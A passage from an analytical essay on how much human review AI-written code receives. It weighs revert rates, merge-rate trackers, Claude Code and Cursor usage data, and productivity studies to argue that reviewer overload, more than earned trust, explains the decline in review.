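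A silent approval is hard to interpret because the reviewer may have read every line and found nothing wrong, or may have just clicked a button. Half of all pull requests already got silent approvals before the mandate, when people still wrote most of the code. Close review was never the norm at this company, and at many others it is probably rarer than outsiders think.

Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more human comments but didn't need more rounds of review.

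This delay was hard to see in the company's overall figures. Before the increase, 90% of the merged pull requests that received human comments went from first commit to merge within about 63 hours. That time rose to 114 hours at its peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the same measure peaked near 66 hours and then fell, because a growing share skipped the wait for human review. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

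### What a steady revert rate can show

The study found little change in two common signs of quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as essentially flat. But because developers opened so many more, the number of unmerged pull requests rose from about two per developer a month to nearly seven. The merge rate is also a poor measure of quality when review has become easier to pass.

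The revert rate is more informative. A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier change, usually because the change broke something. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. That share should have risen if agents had been adding a lot of code that failed quickly and visibly, so the decline is evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

Even when the revert rate is steady, the number of reverts grows with the number of pull requests. If 2% of pull requests are reverts, a team that handles 1,000 a month undoes 20 changes, and one that handles 3,100 undoes 62. Customers experience the total number of broken features rather than the rate.

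The revert rate also leaves out faults that nobody notices. The guesthouse owner would never undo an export that left out the February guest unless she compared the totals. Less review gives people fewer chances to notice faults, so the revert rate can stay the same while the code gets worse. Suppose 4% of changes are faulty and the team finds and reverts half of them, for a revert rate of 2%. If the share of faulty changes rises to 8% and the team finds and reverts only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 2%, but the share of changes with an undiscovered fault rises from 2% to 6%.

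Many teams write a new fix instead of undoing the faulty change. At the usage level of April 2026, AI had multiplied bug-fix pull requests per developer by 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. The researchers had no access to the company's list of reported bugs, so they couldn't tell whether the fixes dealt with old faults that developers finally had time for or new ones from agents. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were more likely to open a bug fix, but they were also more likely to open a new feature, by about the same margin. This is weak evidence against a surge in repairs to AI-written code, though the researchers couldn't tell whether a fix touched the same code as the earlier change.

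Some problems also take longer to appear than the study lasted. AI-written pull requests reached about 90% of the total only near the end of the study, so developers had hardly begun to build on that code.

### Approvals and interruptions in coding tools

Makers of coding tools have data on far more people, but it shows how users supervise an agent while it works, not whether they read the result. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long turns last in Claude Code, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then declined somewhat.

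Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people still supervise the agent as they gain experience, but by watching and stepping in instead of approving each step.

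This is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence that someone was checking the work. In about a third of them, users supplied missing information or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The experienced users let 91% of turns run without interrupting. Claude itself sorted the interruptions by cause, and privacy rules kept people from checking the underlying sessions.

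The approval figures are out of date because Anthropic collected them before auto mode became the default for many sessions. The share of sessions without any manual approval is probably much higher now.

A widely repeated figure from Cursor appears to show a much faster change, but Gergely describes it in two different ways in *The Pulse*. He writes that the share of Cursor users who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% within a month, and calls these users developers who "no longer personally check the code". The heading above that passage refers instead to almost half of AI *changes*. These measures can differ because a small group of heavy users can produce a large share of all changes. Gergely reports that each user in the top 1% generates as much code as about 45 median users, and Cursor says that the most engaged 10% use nearly two-thirds of all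 tokens.

If the busiest tenth of users let every change through without a manual step, they alone could account for a figure of 40% of changes, even if the other 90% of developers still checked theirs. The article is therefore weak evidence for a claim about 40% of developers, or for a jump within a single month. Developers who let an agent commit freely may also still read the whole pull request before merging it.

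### Why deployed agents looked so different in 2025

*Measuring Agents in Production*, a survey published in December 2025, reports that 68% of deployed agents completed at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. That seems hard to reconcile with agents that work for 45 minutes, or with a company that merges a third of its changes without human review.

The results differ partly because the survey asked how many steps an agent *can* carry out before it needs a user's input, a limit the agent's makers often set on purpose, while Anthropic measured how long agents actually ran. The units also differ, since the survey counted steps and Anthropic measured time. If a step takes five seconds, the typical 45-second turn in Claude Code contains nine steps and might also have fallen within the survey's limit. The long runs that attract attention are rare.

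The survey also covered different people and work, with agents used by employees, outside customers and other software. A programmer can run tests and usually undo a bad change before anyone else sees it, but a wrong refund sent by a customer-service agent is harder to reverse. The answers also date from 2025, before the models and habits behind most of the growth He and colleagues recorded.

Some organisations still keep people closely involved, so dates alone don't explain how much review agent work gets. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026) describes agents that change two financial software platforms. A person had to steer or correct them an average of 2.9 times per request, with a median of two. Each request took an average of 7.8 rounds of work by agents and people. If each intervention took one round, the agents handled about five of every eight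 rounds by themselves.

### Merge rates with different denominators

Public data from GitHub, where many programmers store and share their code, shows how often projects accept agents' pull requests. The rates vary so much between trackers that they are weak evidence of which agent is better. The first column of figures below comes from Amplifying's *Coding Agents*. The last two use counts from LogicStar, which divides merged pull requests by closed ones (merged or rejected). The final column instead divides the same number of merged pull requests by all that the agent opened.

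| Author | Amplifying | LogicStar, share of closed | LogicStar, share of opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 91.5% | – | – |
| OpenAI Codex | 87.1% | 93.4% | 86.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 80.5% | 77.4% | 62.5% |
| Cursor | 66.4% | 83.7% | 55.0% |
| Google Jules | 43.3% | 93.0% | 86.6% |
| People | – | 80.3% | 71.6% |

Cursor's merge rate drops from 84% to 55% when open pull requests are included. The trackers' figures for Jules differ by far more than the choice of denominator can explain, so they must cover different periods or projects. Codex has a higher merge rate than people in LogicStar's count, but a tool that lets its user inspect the work before opening a pull request will have fewer rejections, so the higher rate doesn't show that Codex writes better code.

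People can also merge an agent's work into their own projects without anyone else reviewing it. Amplifying warns that a high merge rate with a low review rate means people are doing this. Its *Autonomy* page covers merged agent pull requests in projects that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark. Someone other than the author had reviewed 55.7% of them in one version of the page and 45.5% in another. The samples contained only 230 and 268 pull requests, so each figure could be off by about six percentage points from chance alone, and the evidence doesn't support an estimate more precise than "about half".

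Whether a change is merged also depends on the reviewer's standards. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests.

Cursor's own figures suggest that people still contribute a good deal through conversation. In June 2026, about a third of conversations in which a person gave its cloud agents a single instruction led to a pull request, and 67% of those pull requests were merged. Over four in five conversations with 12 or more exchanges led to a pull request, and 59% of those were merged. That is about 22 merged pull requests per 100 single-instruction conversations and at least 47 per 100 long ones. The extra exchanges may not have caused the whole difference, because people may give up early on hopeless tasks.

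### More code than finished software

If agents make writing code much faster, people should eventually get more software to use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for this effect in data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched developers who used AI tools with similar ones who didn't and followed both groups over time. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the cumulative increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

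Much less of the increase reached users. MIT Sloan, where Demirer works, reports 50% more projects and 30% more releases. The researchers also found moderately more new apps on four big app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

They blame the steps that people still have to do, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The higher this number, the more easily extra AI work can make up for a shortage of human work. At zero, the two are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other.

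A simplified calculation shows how restrictive 0.25 is. If AI work *A* and human work *H* have equal weight and both start at 1, economists' standard formula for this elasticity is:

output = (½ × *A*^−3 + ½ × *H*^−3)^(−1/3)

If AI work rises by 180%, to 2.8, and human work stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by no more than 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, so it may be luck that the result is close to the 30% that Demirer and colleagues measured.

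The number of releases is an imperfect measure of output, since a team could put three times as many improvements into each one. If teams had done that, people would presumably have used the software more, but total app use did not rise.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the doubling at He's company, because the two studies measured different stages. He and colleagues counted pull requests, which come well before a release, and they say they can't tell from their data what the added code accomplished. The company had also eased one of the human bottlenecks by letting more changes merge without human review. That speeds up merging, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to build or find customers who want it.

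### Maintenance and later faults

Evidence on how well agents' code lasts is mixed. In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) found that developers of open-source projects rewrote or removed more of agents' code over time than of human code. This higher churn can be a sign of faults, but also of a young project whose plans keep changing.

Other research findings are mixed. He and colleagues cite a study of open-source projects in which Cursor brought a short-term gain in speed and a lasting increase in complexity. They also cite a controlled experiment in which code written with AI was no harder for other developers to extend later. A University of Chicago study of Cursor's agent, covered in LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025), found 39% more merged pull requests without a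 rise in reverts or bug fixes. At the company level, Google's yearly survey of software teams linked AI use in 2025 to faster delivery but also to more instability, according to Dubach's *93 of developers use ai coding tools. productivity hasnt moved*.

These results could all be right. Most of the reassuring ones concern reverts within weeks, which are a different problem from a complicated design that slows a team down two years later.

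### Earned trust or too much to read

People might review less because agents have become reliable, which would be reasonable, and some evidence supports this explanation. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

The records of He's company fit overload better than the idea that reviewers had learned AI-written changes needed less checking. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were as likely as others to get a human review, and they drew slightly more comments. If reviewers had learned to check AI-written changes less, they should have skipped those more often. Instead, human review became less common for all kinds of changes, as happens when reviewers run out of time. The comparison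 is limited because few pull requests without the AI label were left by the end.

The amount of careful review per person barely changed either. To keep commenting on 39% of pull requests, the company's reviewers would have had to comment on about 121 of every 310 instead of 65. Doing nearly twice as many careful reviews would have taken time from the same working day in which the company wanted twice as much code.

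Developers' answers also suggest that trust isn't the main reason they skip review. In a survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, yet only 48% said they always checked it before committing it. Many of those who sometimes skip the check evidently have doubts about the code, though few programmers would fully trust a colleague's code either. At OpenAI, Lopopolo's team likewise stopped requiring review because changes were piling up, although StrongDM ruled out review on principle.

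Running several agents at once makes the shortage worse. Among Cursor's most engaged users, 86.6% had started a new conversation while another agent was still working, compared with 25.2% of users between the 50th and 90th percentiles. Someone who supervises four agents can watch each one for at most a quarter of the time, and less if they also read the code.

The steady revert rate may have reassured the company that it could keep reviewing less, but it can't have been why review declined, since it became known only afterward. A direct test would be to read a random sample of the unreviewed changes closely and count the faults. On the scale of the earlier table, checking one in ten of them would add about 10 careful reviews to the 65 people already do.
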